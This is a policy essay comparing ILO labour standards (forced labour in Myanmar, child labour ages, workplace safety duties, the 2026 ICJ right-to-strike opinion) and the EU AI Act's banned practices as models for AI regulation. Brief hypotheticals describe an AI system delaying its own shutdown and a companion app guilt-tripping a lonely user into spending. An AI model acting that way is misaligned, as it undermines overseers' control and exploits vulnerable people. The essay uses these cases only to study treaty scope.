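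More than half of forced labour occurs in upper-middle-income and high-income countries, which have roughly half the world's people, so poverty does not fully explain it. Migrant workers are about three times as likely as other workers to be in forced labour.

So a ban can be nearly universal and still be widely broken. That doesn't show that the ban is useless, since nobody knows how many people would be in forced labour without it. The ban binds governments, but about six in seven victims work for private employers, whom governments have to find and prosecute. It's hard to see how a numeric rule would make that easier. But counting victims, as the ILO does, is an effective way to get policymakers' attention, according to *The ILO’s governance of forced labour*.

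### Myanmar and Article 33

The ILO's hardest case has been Myanmar, where the government itself was the main offender. In 1996, 25 workers' delegates to the International Labour Conference filed a complaint, and the ILO appointed a commission of inquiry, its highest form of investigation. The commission's three members reported in 1998 that soldiers and officials across the country were forcing civilians to carry army supplies, build roads and railways, and work in military camps. They rejected the government's claim that much of this work was voluntary and followed a national tradition of donating labour. The commission told the government to amend two colonial-era laws that let officials demand labour, to stop the practice, and to punish those responsible.

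When Myanmar's government failed to comply, the Conference used Article 33 of the ILO's constitution for the first time in June 2000. The article lets the Conference take measures to secure compliance with a commission's recommendations. The ILO cannot impose tariffs or an embargo, so the Conference asked governments, employers and unions to review their relations with Myanmar and make sure these did not help to perpetuate forced labour.

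The results came slowly. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and agreed in 2007 to a procedure through which victims could complain, but the army went on using forced labour. In 2011 the generals handed power to a nominally civilian government, which replaced the two colonial laws and made forced labour a crime. According to an ILO resolution, the Conference lifted most of its measures in 2012 but kept the request to review relations, which it ended a year later.

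Article 33 probably deserves little credit for the change of government. The European Union had already withdrawn Myanmar's trade preferences over forced labour in 1997, and the United States banned imports in 2003 after an attack on the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy. The generals had been planning their own transition for years and wanted to depend less on China. The ILO more plausibly influenced what the new government did once it had decided on reform. The ILO had an office in the country and a specific list of demands, one of which the new laws met.

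Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021. A second commission of inquiry found serious breaches of the conventions on forced labour and freedom of association, and in June 2025 the Conference invoked Article 33 against Myanmar again. The Conference has used the article against only one other country, Belarus, in 2023, for violating union rights. Fortify Rights (2025), a human rights organization, reported that the new resolution on Myanmar passed by consensus and covered supplies of weapons, jet fuel and money. The regime called the resolution "politically motivated", according to The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025).

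The European Union's *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), a statement from March, welcomed the release of three prominent labour activists in October 2025 and nine more in February 2026. The second commission had asked for one of the October releases. But the regime also had other reasons to look lenient, including the elections it held that winter.

Forced labour continued. The European Union's *ILC114*, a statement from June 2026, described reports of systematic forced labour and forced recruitment by the army and other armed groups, including of Rohingya men and boys. Conscription can fall within the military exception, so investigators have to ask whether a law authorised the recruitment and what the recruits had to do. The ILO was still setting up a confidential system to record violations.

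Outside pressure was also incomplete. Singsit (2026) reported in *IndustriALL demands ILO cut funding to Myanmar junta over labour abuse* that a year after the resolution, the union federation IndustriALL was still calling for more sanctions and an end to trade preferences. The regime does seem to care about its standing at the ILO. By September 2026 it was seeking help from other South-East Asian governments to get back into the organization's meetings, according to a Burmese-language report by Radio Free Asia. Aung Naing (2026), in *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands*, reported another complaint in November, about a rule that migrant workers must send home 25% of their wages.

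Both commissions could say what the army was doing and why it was forced labour, but they lacked power over a government willing to ignore them. This was a greater obstacle than vagueness in both periods, and Bueno and Landau conclude that the ILO can do little about such states. The first commission took about sixteen months to reach its findings, and the laws it objected to remained for more than a decade afterwards.

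## Child labour and workplace safety: where the labour floor needs ages and degrees

An inspector can recognise forced labour by finding out whether a worker agreed to the job and is free to leave it. Child labour and unsafe work are harder to recognise, because someone must first decide when childhood ends and how much danger is acceptable, since every workplace has some. The ILO wrote ages into its core conventions on child labour, but it set no figure for acceptable danger when it added safety to the core in 2022.

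### The ages in the 1973 convention

The ILO's *Convention (No. 138) concerning minimum age for admission to employment* (1973) requires each ratifying state to set a minimum age for work, within limits that depend on the kind of work and the country's level of development.

| Kind of work | Lowest age allowed | Lowest age in a less developed country |
|---|---|---|
| Work in general | 15, or the end of compulsory schooling if that is later | 14, at first |
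| Light work | 13 | 12 |
| Hazardous work | 18, or 16 with full protection and training | The same |

The general minimum age for work can't be lower than the age at which compulsory schooling ends, so a country that keeps children in school until 16 can't let them take full-time jobs at 15. Light work, such as a Saturday paper round, is unlikely to harm children or interfere with their schooling. National authorities decide which jobs count as light work and how many hours children may do them. They also decide which jobs are hazardous, after consulting employers and unions.

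A government may initially set the minimum working age at 14 if the country's "economy and educational facilities are insufficiently developed". This makes practical sense, because keeping a 14-year-old out of work does little good if there is no school for her to attend. The government must first consult employers and unions. In its later reports to the ILO, it must either state that its reason still holds or name a date for giving up the lower age. The ILO's 1919 convention on working hours named the countries that could have weaker limits. By 1973, the ILO let governments judge their own level of development, provided they kept justifying their assessment. It set no final deadline, so a government can give the same justification for decades.

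The lower age does not extend to hazardous work. The ILO allowed for poverty where the main harm to the child was lost schooling, but not where the job could maim him. Article 5 weakens this protection by letting a less developed country initially apply the convention only to certain industries. These must include mining, factories, construction and commercial plantations, but can exclude small family farms that grow food for local use and don't regularly hire workers. Article 4, which permits other exclusions, rules them out for hazardous work. Article 5 has no such exception, so a child who sprays pesticide on the family plot may have no protection under the convention.

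None of the first seven states to ratify chose 14 as its minimum age. Zambia and West Germany declared 15, and Libya declared 18. Governments that wanted a lower age may have chosen not to ratify.

Age is a convenient measure because an employer can check it on a birth certificate, and the convention requires employers to keep a register of workers under 18. Age is only a rough guide to what a child can safely do, but lawmakers accept the errors because judging every child individually would be slow and easy to abuse. Compute thresholds in AI law are similarly convenient, since it is easier to measure how much computation went into a model than how dangerous the model is. But a compute threshold goes out of date much faster than a minimum age, because developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation, while children mature at about the same speed in every generation.

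### Naming the worst practices

The ILO took a different approach in its second core convention on child labour, the ILO's *International Labour Convention (No. 182) Concerning the Prohibition and Immediate Action* (1999). It protects everyone under 18 from four kinds of treatment:

- slavery and similar practices, including trafficking, debt bondage and forced recruitment for armed conflict
- prostitution and pornography
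- illicit activities such as drug trafficking
- work that is likely to harm a child's health, safety or morals

States must act against all four immediately, and poor countries don't get a lower age. The preamble acknowledges that poverty causes much of the world's child labour, but the convention doesn't relax the rule for that reason. Article 8 instead tells states to help one another, including with schooling and reducing poverty.

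The age of 18 matters less here than 15 does in the earlier convention. A shop that hires a 14-year-old breaks the law only because of her age, and could lawfully give her the same job two years later. Holding a 17-year-old in debt bondage would still be illegal after he turned 18, because the ban on forced labour protects adults too. Age does determine whether hazardous work is legal, since adults may work in mines and sawmills.

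The convention also gives governments the most discretion over hazardous work. Each state draws up its own list of hazardous jobs after consulting employers and unions, finds out where children are doing them, and revises the list periodically. An accompanying ILO recommendation suggests what to consider, such as heavy loads, toxic substances and night work. Two states could therefore both comply even if only one bars 17-year-olds from working in sawmills.

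Governments could divide an AI agreement in the same way, naming a few forbidden practices in the treaty and leaving national regulators to list other dangerous uses as systems change. They would probably agree sooner than if they negotiated one complete list. But developers might then move to countries with shorter lists, and a software company can move more easily than a mine.

### How much the narrower form helped

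Convention No. 182 reached universal ratification in 2020, after 21 years. The minimum age convention had only seven ratifications after three years and 46 after 21 years. The encyclopedia entry *Minimum Age Convention, 1973* gives a total of 176 by July 2023, which still does not include every member state.

Much of the gap comes from timing, so it is weaker evidence for naming practices instead of setting ages than it looks. Governments were ratifying core conventions slowly during the minimum age convention's first two decades. In *The Recognition of Occupational Safety and Health as a Fundamental Principle*, the ILO's legal adviser, Politakis (2022), counted more than 580 new ratifications of the eight original core conventions after the 1998 Declaration, and gave the Declaration much of the credit. The minimum age convention shared in the increase. Albania joined in 1998, Angola in 2001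 and Armenia in 2006, according to *ILO Convention C138*, a table compiled by the UN refugee agency (UNHCR).

A fairer comparison covers only the years when both conventions were gaining support. Of the ILO's 181 members in June 2008, about 135 had not ratified the minimum age convention at the end of 1994. Over the next thirteen and a half years, 104 of them did so. At least 119 of the same states ratified the narrower Convention No. 182, and they did so within nine years. The narrower convention did better, but most of these governments still accepted minimum ages once the ILO was pressing them to.

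The texts suggest that the remaining governments were reluctant to accept a general minimum age. The minimum age convention already barred under-18s from most hazardous work and left the list of jobs to each state. Convention No. 182 largely repeats that rule and adds bans on practices that hardly any government would defend in public, but it sets no general minimum age. A general age affects far more families because it makes ordinary jobs illegal for children below it. Similarly, governments drafting AI prohibitions could agree fairly quickly to ban practices that no reputable developer admits to, but should expect to argue for longer over a figure that restricts everyday business.

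### The decision to add safety

On 10 June 2022, the International Labour Conference added "a safe and healthy working environment" to the 1998 Declaration and gave core status to Conventions No. 155 (1981) and No. 187 (2006). *Fields, Frames and Fundamental Rights* (Silva and Thomas, 2025) describes a union campaign that had lasted 25 years.

The European Union had suggested the change in 2017, but delegates could not agree on it at the ILO's centenary conference in 2019. Employers proposed calling the promotion of safety "an important foundation of decent work", which would have kept it out of the core. Latin American and Caribbean governments wanted no reference to the 1998 Declaration. The delegates settled for a statement that safe conditions are fundamental to decent work and asked the ILO's governing body for proposals.

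The scale of the harm gave supporters a strong case. Politakis cites an estimate by the ILO and the World Health Organization that work-related disease and injury killed 1.9 million people in 2016. Supporters also had a good legal basis, since the preamble to the ILO's constitution calls for the protection of workers against sickness, disease and injury. In *The Slow Revival of Working Conditions Rights*, the labour lawyer McCann (2022) called safety's place in the core "rightful, even self-evident" and hoped that its inclusion would help efforts on wages and hours.

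The International Organisation of Employers (IOE), which represents business at the ILO, opposed the change in 2021. Hazards' *It's fundamental* (2021), an article in a magazine sympathetic to unions, reports that the IOE argued that safety fitted badly with the other core rights and that irresponsible workers were often to blame for accidents. The first objection has some merit, because a government can say that it has abolished forced labour but not that it has finished making workplaces safe. The second is weaker, because employers decide which machines to buy and how fast to run them. The 2022 resolution partly accommodated the second objection by recording that governments, employers and workers share responsibility for safety.

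Poorer countries worried more about trade. Many trade agreements refer to the 1998 Declaration, and these governments feared that a longer list would add conditions they had never accepted. Zanobetti (2022), in *Recognition of a Safe and Healthy Working Environment as a Fundamental Principle*, describes the clause that delegates added to reassure them, under which the resolution does not affect existing trade and investment agreements "in any unintended manner". (She also argues that the two safety conventions now bind every member, which goes too far, since membership commits a state only to the principles.)

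Desirée LeClercq, another labour lawyer, objected that the clause left safety with weaker enforcement than the other core rights, because a country could face trade sanctions over forced labour but not over unsafe factories. Politakis replied that a non-binding resolution could not have changed trade treaties. He seems right about the law, and some trade agreements already covered safety separately. But LeClercq accurately describes the result under older agreements that list only the original four rights.

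The amendment also weakened the theory that core rights are "enabling rights", which help workers to win everything else. A saw guard protects a worker's hand but does nothing for her bargaining power. Politakis notes that no delegate objected to adding safety on this ground, and concludes that the list of core rights was never closed. The list still excludes wages and hours, even though the study behind the figure of 1.9 million deaths attributed about 750,000 of them to long working hours, more than to any other risk it examined.

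### A safety duty without an accident rate

If the ILO had tried to set a maximum rate of deaths or injuries at work, it would have met the same difficulty as with a common wage. Politakis reports that the number of fatal accidents per 100,000 workers is four to five times as high in Africa and Asia as in Europe. A limit near the European rate would have put many poor states in breach immediately, and a limit they could meet would have required nothing of Europe. A country's accident rate also depends on the jobs its people do, since miners die at work more often than bank clerks. And a government could lower its reported rate by recording fewer accidents.

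The ILO's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), No. 155, relies on a duty instead. Under Article 16, employers must ensure that workplaces, machinery and processes are safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The convention doesn't define the phrase, but a well-known interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. Under that interpretation, an employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may leave the risk in place only if these would be grossly disproportionate to it.

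Suppose a sawmill has a blade that could take off a worker's hand. A guard costs $300, so the owner must fit one, whether the mill is in Sweden or Cameroon. The owner need not spend $5 million to replace the whole production line with robots, which might prevent a few remaining minor injuries. If robots become cheap, the owner could have to install them without any change in the law.

A fixed figure doesn't adjust in this way. Some ILO conventions on particular hazards set numeric limits, but these conventions remain outside the core. The 1971 convention on benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, set a ceiling of 25 parts per million in workplace air. In 1987 the United States adopted a limit of 1 part per million, averaged over a working day.

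Convention No. 155 leaves such figures to national authorities. Under Article 11, they decide which substances and processes to prohibit, limit or license. They must also set up a system for reporting accidents, publish annual statistics and hold inquiries into serious cases. The government can use these statistics to decide where to act, but no particular accident rate puts a state in breach. States may carry out these tasks "progressively", and Article 4 lets them take national conditions into account when setting their safety policy.

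The ILO's *Convention (No.187) concerning the Promotional Framework for Occupational Safety and Health* requires even less by way of results. States must promote "continuous improvement" through a national policy, system and programme. A state with dangerous factories can comply if it is taking active steps to make them safer.

Employers and unions preferred different conventions. Hazards reports that unions wanted No. 155 together with No. 161, on occupational health services. After the Conference chose No. 155 and No. 187, the IOE's *Occupational Safety and Health as the new Fundamental Principle and Rights* (2022) advised governments to start with No. 187, because it allows a step-by-step approach while No. 155 places direct obligations on employers.

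One rule in Convention No. 155 does not depend on what is practicable. Under Article 19(f), when a worker reports what she reasonably believes is an imminent and serious danger to life or health, the employer cannot make workers return while such a danger continues. Someone still has to judge whether a danger is imminent and serious, but the employer cannot use lost production to justify sending workers back.

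### Who can carry out the duties

Because these duties have no fixed content, employers and inspectors need expertise to apply them. An inspector can see at a glance whether a saw has a guard, but needs much more skill to judge whether a factory owner has identified the main risks and done enough about them.

Walters, James and Johnstone (2024), in *Fundamental principles and realities of practice*, reviewed research on workplace safety in low- and middle-income countries and found that most had safety laws but lacked the means to apply them. They cite a survey covering 79 countries in which more than 90% of respondents said their country had safety rules, but respondents thought the rules were only partially enforced. Inspectors visited fewer than 1% of Indonesia's palm oil businesses each year. The legal duties also tend to protect employees, but more than 60% of the world's workers are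 in the informal economy, where many have no formal employer. Some governments have enough inspectors but choose not to enforce the law because they fear driving investment away.

Walters and colleagues point out that small firms struggle with such duties in rich countries as well. A flexible duty can therefore burden a small firm more than a precise rule would, even though the flexibility was partly meant to suit firms and countries of every kind. The IOE also expects multinationals to face pressure to impose new safety rules on suppliers in developing countries, although the conventions bind only states.

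It's too early to say whether core status has made workplaces safer. By January 2023, 75 states had ratified No. 155 and 59 had ratified No. 187, each well under half the membership. Some have joined since, including the Netherlands, for which No. 187 took effect in October 2025, according to the entry *Convention concerning the promotional framework for occupational safety and health* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

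### Safety duties for AI developers

Of all the core labour standards, workplace safety is the closest precedent for AI safety. The ILO's members made safety itself a universal right and chose duties and a process to give effect to it, although governments had been collecting accident statistics for generations and could have used them to set a rate. AI regulators have almost no comparable record of catastrophes, so they would find it harder still to justify a required level of safety by pointing to experience. (Nuclear regulators do use numeric risk limits, but they oversee a much narrower technology.)

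An AI law on this model would require developers to reduce the risk of catastrophe so far as is reasonably practicable and to report serious incidents. A regulator could then ban or limit particular dangers as it learned about them. The duty to reduce risk could apply to every developer, and developers would have to do more as safeguards improved.

The workplace safety duty has two weaknesses as a model for AI rules when the possible harm is mass death. Workplace regulators can tighten the rules after small accidents, but an AI regulator might get no such warning. The duty also requires employers to weigh risk against cost. On the English interpretation, a developer would have to accept almost any expense to avoid a large chance of catastrophe, including that of not releasing an AI system. But if the developer puts the chance at one in a billion, ordinary testing may look sufficient. The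 developer's obligations would therefore depend on an estimate that nobody knows how to check, even though the law contained no number.

The convention also leaves it unclear whether an employer may take fewer precautions because it lacks money. If it may, a ten-person company could lawfully do less than a large one with an equally dangerous model. That may be tolerable when the danger is a badly lit staircase, but a pathogen made with a small company's help would be just as deadly as one made with a large company's.

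For dangers on that scale, Article 19(f) is a better model than "reasonably practicable". A comparable AI rule would require a developer to suspend a system when its staff reasonably believed that the system posed an imminent and serious danger, regardless of cost. Article 13 of the same convention protects workers who walk away from such a danger, and AI developers' staff would need similar protection for speaking up. The rule would still fail if nobody noticed the danger in time, so developers would also need a duty to look for it.

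## The right to strike: a core right whose scope was never written down

Convention No. 87 of 1948, the ILO's core treaty on freedom of association, does not mention strikes, and unions and employers argued for more than thirty years over whether it protects the right to strike. This dispute was more basic than those over the ILO's safety conventions, where employers may be unsure only how much protection is required. In May 2026 the International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, concluded that Convention No. 87 does protect the right to strike, but did not settle what the right includes.

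### A treaty that does not mention strikes

Article 2 of the convention gives workers and employers the right to set up and join organisations of their own choosing. Under Article 3, those organisations may write their own rules, elect their representatives, organise their "administration and activities" and set their programmes. Article 10 defines an organisation as one whose purpose is to further and defend the interests of workers or employers. Article 8 requires everyone to respect the law of the land when using these rights, but also forbids states to pass laws that impair them. Article 9 lets each state decide how far the guarantees apply to its armed forces and police.

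The drafters knew they were leaving strikes out. The International Court of Justice's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) recounts how this happened. In 1947 the American Federation of Labor wanted the ILO to ask how far states protected the right to strike, but the UN council that passed the subject on to the ILO did not mention strikes in its request. On strikes, the ILO's staff then asked governments only whether the treaty should state that letting public officials form unions left their right to strike undecided. Most governments that replied said yes. The Netherlands and Norway wanted the whole subject of strikes kept separate. The staff thought strikes belonged under the Conference's agenda item on conciliation and arbitration, and dropped the provision.

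### How the committees read it in

The ILO's supervisory bodies gradually came to treat the right to strike as protected by Convention No. 87. In 1952 the Committee on Freedom of Association, considering a complaint about Jamaica, called it an essential part of trade union rights but did not connect it with the convention. In 1959 the Committee of Experts wrote only that a ban on strikes might conflict with the convention. By 1983 it considered a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 it wrote that the right of unions to organise their activities under Article 3 "includes recourse to strikes". Five commissions of inquiry have also found the right in the convention, from the first in 1971 on Greece to the latest in 2023 on Myanmar.

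Each step was modest and sensibly argued, since a union that can never strike has little bargaining power. Together, the steps changed what governments had to do. A state that ratified in the 1950s accepted a text about forming and running unions. Forty years later, a committee was telling it that the same text limited its strike laws, although the Conference had never voted on the change.

In 1989 employers' delegates began to object that nothing in the text implied a right to strike and that the drafters had not intended one. They also denied that the Committee of Experts had authority to interpret conventions. In 2013 they pointed out that the ILO's constitution gives that power to the International Court of Justice, and asked the committee to state in its reports that its views were not binding.

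The objection about authority had a firm basis, because Article 37 of the constitution sends disputes over interpretation to the Court. But the committee can't judge whether a government has complied with a convention without first deciding what the convention requires, and it could have done very little if it had waited for the Court each time.

### From the 2012 breakdown to the Court

The dispute escalated at the International Labour Conference of 2012, when employers refused to discuss any case that involved a right to strike. The committee of government, employer and worker delegates that examines individual countries could not agree on a list of cases. It therefore examined none that year, including those of countries accused of using forced labour or child labour. The committee resumed work in later years but kept the right to strike out of its conclusions.

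Negotiations failed to settle the dispute. In 2015 the governments on the ILO's Governing Body, its executive, declared that workers could not fully enjoy freedom of association without a right to strike, but the employers did not change their position. In 2023 the workers' group and 36 governments asked the Governing Body to refer the dispute to the Court (ILO, *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group*, 2023). The Governing Body agreed that November by 33 votes to 21, according to CEBRI's *O direito de greve*, a Brazilian analysis. All 14 worker members and 19 governments voted in favour, while all 14 employer members and seven governments voted against, according to a trade union report of the vote.

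The employers now opposed a referral to the only body that, by their own account, could interpret the convention. In IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue to Define the Scope*, they argued that the referral undermined the Conference and made states' obligations less predictable. They wanted the Conference to negotiate a solution, which, unlike a yes-or-no question to judges, would have let them bargain over the limits of the right.

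The workers' group originally proposed also asking the Court whether the Committee of Experts could find a right to strike in the convention and then specify the right's limits. The Governing Body removed this question before the vote, so it asked the Court whether the right existed but not who could define it.

### The steps in the Court's reasoning

On 21 May 2026 the judges decided by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. They used the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which courts also apply to older treaties.

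The judges began with the ordinary meaning of the words. An activity is any action taken to pursue an aim, and unions exist to defend workers' interests. Workers strike for that purpose, so a strike can be one of the "activities" in Article 3. Articles 8 and 9 limit the convention's rights, but neither excludes strikes. They added that a right to strike suits the convention's purpose of improving working conditions through freedom of association.

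The judges then considered whether the way states applied the treaty showed that they agreed on its meaning. A large majority had accepted the committees' reading, but some had objected, and the judges held that these objections ruled out any finding of agreement.

The judges found more support in other treaties. The 1966 covenant on economic and social rights expressly protects the right to strike, as long as people exercise it in line with national law. Its companion covenant on civil and political rights protects freedom of association, and the committee that monitors it has treated that freedom as covering strikes for more than 25 years. Only four parties to Convention No. 87 belong to neither covenant: the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia. The judges reviewed what each had told the ILO and found no objection to the right. They concluded that the covenants helped establish a common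 understanding that freedom of association includes strikes.

Finally, the Court checked this result against other evidence. It found the drafting records inconclusive, because the discussions had mostly concerned public officials. The practice of most states supported its reading, as did regional treaties and court rulings from Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas. The Court also gave weight to the ILO committees' opinions, though it stressed that it was not bound by them.

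The judges added a caveat in paragraph 140. Their conclusion did not settle the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right.

### The dissents and other criticisms

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud voted against. UN Geneva's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* summarises two of their dissents. Peter Tomka argued that the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organisations, but not particular forms of economic pressure. Xue Hanqin called the majority's reasoning "human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation" and thought the Court should have focused on the text and drafting history.

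Tomka has a point about Article 3, because most of what it lists (rules, elections, administration) concerns how an organisation runs itself. But Article 10 is harder for him to explain, since a union can hardly defend its members' interests by internal administration alone. The drafting history partly supports Xue, because the ILO's staff thought strikes belonged elsewhere, but it shows that the drafters postponed the question rather than rejecting the right.

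The majority's use of the covenants looks weaker. The judges could not find agreement in how states applied the convention because a few states had objected. Yet they found a common understanding even though Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland had opposed the majority's reading during the case. The judges replied that none of the four had rejected the right to strike when joining the covenant on economic and social rights. But a state can accept the right under that covenant and still deny that a different treaty contains it. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) agreed with the outcome but questioned how the Court had treated the consent of states.

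Some participants also argued that the ILO has its own tradition of relying heavily on drafting records, because employers and workers help negotiate its treaties. The Court rejected this argument and gave the records no more weight than it would for any other treaty. *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?* (Gupta, 2026) discusses the argument.

### What remained open in November 2026

The International Trade Union Confederation welcomed the opinion for restoring "legal certainty" (STTK, *ITUC welcomes ICJ confirmation that the right to strike is protected*, 2026). The opinion restored certainty only about whether the right exists. A government can't tell from it which of its strike laws must change. The opinion also isn't binding, though courts and governments usually take such opinions seriously.

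CPNN's *Labor Unions Celebrate World Court Ruling Enshrining Right to Strike* quotes ILAW, a network of union lawyers, which expects the Court's opinion to help workers challenge long lists of "essential services" whose staff may not strike. ILAW also mentions criminal penalties for strikers and bans on strikes that support other workers or make a political demand. The Court did not rule on any of these restrictions.

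The Governing Body decided in 2023 to consider follow-up once it had the opinion, and the ILO expected it to do so at its 358th session in November 2026. Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026) reports that the session gave Houngbo a second term and that he has promised to strengthen the ILO's standard-setting and supervision, but it mentions no decision on strikes. The Governing Body could, among other options, let the supervisory committees continue case by case or ask the Conference to negotiate a separate convention on strikes. Employers would probably prefer a negotiation, since they have long disputed the experts' authority and the Court did not decide that question.

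### Would a fuller text have won fewer ratifications?

The open wording had advantages. By 2024, 158 states had ratified Convention No. 87, including many that restrict strikes heavily. The ILO's committees could also respond to new kinds of restriction without asking the Conference to amend the treaty.

Because the scope of the right to strike was never written down, states and employers could not tell what they had accepted. Alston had complained that the principles in the 1998 Declaration were vague. Defenders could answer that the conventions supplied the detail, but the relevant convention supplied none on strikes. Its meaning on strikes came from committees whose authority the employers disputed. In 2012 that dispute kept the Conference's committee from examining any country's breaches of any convention, though the Committee of Experts continued to report.

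A defender of the drafters could argue that a detailed text would have won fewer ratifications. The replies from 1948 lend this some support, because governments were wary of promising public officials a right to strike, and a few wanted no mention of strikes at all. A treaty that leaves a good deal uncertain may still protect more workers than a precise one if it has 158 parties instead of 60.

The covenant on economic and social rights is evidence against part of that reply. It names the right to strike and has 173 parties, more than Convention No. 87. Few of them entered reservations (formal exceptions to a treaty) about strikes, and most of those concern public officials or essential services. The comparison is imperfect, since the covenant covers many other rights and dates from 1966, and ILO conventions do not permit reservations. Still, it suggests that states were willing to accept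 a right to strike in principle and objected mainly to the details. The drafters of 1948 could perhaps have written one sentence recognising the right, subject to national law, without losing many ratifications. The ILO would still have had to argue about the right's limits, but not about whether it existed.

### What a number could have settled

A treaty could have settled some of those limits with numbers. For example, it could have barred states from demanding more than ten days' notice of a strike, or from requiring more than half of a union's members to vote in a strike ballot. Norway and Malawi could share such figures more easily than a minimum wage, because the figures don't depend on what a country can afford. Governments with different traditions of industrial relations would still have disagreed about them, and might have refused to ratify the treaty.

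But a numeric level could not have settled whether the convention protected strikes at all, which was the main subject of the dispute from 1989 to 2026. It also could not have settled whether teachers provide an essential service, whether workers may strike against a government's policy, or who has the final say on such questions. A treaty could require a third of trains to run during a strike, but its drafters would first have to agree that railways are essential.

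An AI prohibition could easily lead to a similar dispute over scope. Suppose a treaty banned systems that "evade human control", and five years later a regulator decided that this covered a system that delays its own shutdown to finish a task. Developers would object that they had never agreed to that, much as employers did over strikes. Their objection would be stronger than the employers' if the regulator could fine them, because the ILO's committees only make recommendations. Negotiators could prevent this dispute by addressing the case in the treaty, but not by setting a maximum probability of harm.

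Drafters of an AI safety ban could not foresee every case, so they would also need to name a body to interpret the ban and set a deadline for its answers. The ILO's Governing Body asked the International Court of Justice for an urgent opinion on the right to strike, and the judges took thirty months. Companies can release several generations of AI models in that time.

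## The EU AI Act: banned practices beside a computing threshold

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), adopted in 2024, bans a list of practices, such as social scoring, whoever carries them out. A separate chapter covers dangers that could kill large numbers of people, such as help with biological weapons. It imposes process duties on the developers of the most powerful models but bans nothing. The EU's qualitative floor for AI therefore does not cover catastrophic risk.

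### The practices in Article 5

The first eight bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and lawmakers added two more that took effect on 2 December 2026. The table summarises the adopted text, which the Council of the European Union published, and the amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Significant harm must result or be reasonably likely |
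| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same |
| Social scoring | The resulting treatment must be unrelated to the original context, unjustified or disproportionate |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | The prediction must rest solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building facial recognition databases from internet or CCTV images | The scraping must be untargeted |
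| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are lawful |
| Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality | Labelling of lawfully acquired data and some police work are lawful |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Police may do it for three purposes |
| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Developers are liable only if they intended this or lacked adequate safeguards |
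| Making child sexual abuse material | The same, and authorised police work and safety testing are lawful |

Most of the bans apply to "providers", who develop a system and put it on the market, and to "deployers", who use one in their work. Small companies are not exempt, and neither are developers that release their systems under an open-source licence. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to research and testing before a system reaches the market.

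The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, according to WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024). For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with revenue of €100 billion could owe €7 billion, while a start-up with revenue of €10 million could owe at most €700,000 for the same conduct. In 2026 lawmakers extended the lower cap to somewhat larger companies for other breaches of the Act, but not for banned practices. The EU adjusts the penalty to a company's size but keeps the prohibition the same, which is a sensible way to apply one minimum standard to developers of different sizes.

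### The exceptions for police

Police may not use systems that identify people at a distance in real time, such as live facial recognition cameras, in places open to the public. They may still do so if it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
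- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

Each member state decides whether to permit any of these uses, so a police force can look for a kidnapped child this way only if national law allows it. The force must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get permission from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency it can start without permission if it applies within 24 hours, but if permission is refused, it must stop and delete the results. Member states may also pass stricter laws, so the ban sets a minimum, as an ILO convention does.

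Campaigners such as European Digital Rights wanted a complete ban, and they have reason to be dissatisfied with the wording. Article 5 prohibits police from using live identification but does not stop companies from selling it. It also covers only identification without significant delay. Police who run yesterday's footage through the same software come under the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which impose process duties. The 2026 amendments postponed those rules to December 2027. Defenders reply that police need permission for each use and that the three purposes are narrow. That is a fair answer about live identification, but it doesn't address recorded footage. The forced labour convention has a similar weakness, since its exceptions also mostly benefit the state.

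### Manipulation and social scoring

An authority that suspects unlawful manipulation must establish that the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It must also show that these techniques were meant to materially distort a person's behaviour, or did so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must have made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must have caused significant harm or been reasonably likely to. The provider need not have intended any harm. Common advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulation.

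Four words in that test ("materially", "appreciably", "reasonably" and "significant") are matters of degree. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) to help authorities apply them. One of the examples, which nobody is likely to dispute, is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to defraud someone.

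A companion app would be harder to judge. Suppose it tells a lonely user that it will suffer if she logs off, and she ends up spending €200 a month on it. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and an authority should consider its severity, context, cumulative effects, scale, intensity, duration and reversibility, as well as the person's vulnerability. A court might find that €200 a month is significant harm to a pensioner but not to a well-paid lawyer. Much like the ILO's eleven signs of forced labour, the guidelines set no monetary threshold and assign no weights to the factors, so two regulators could reach different conclusions about the same app.

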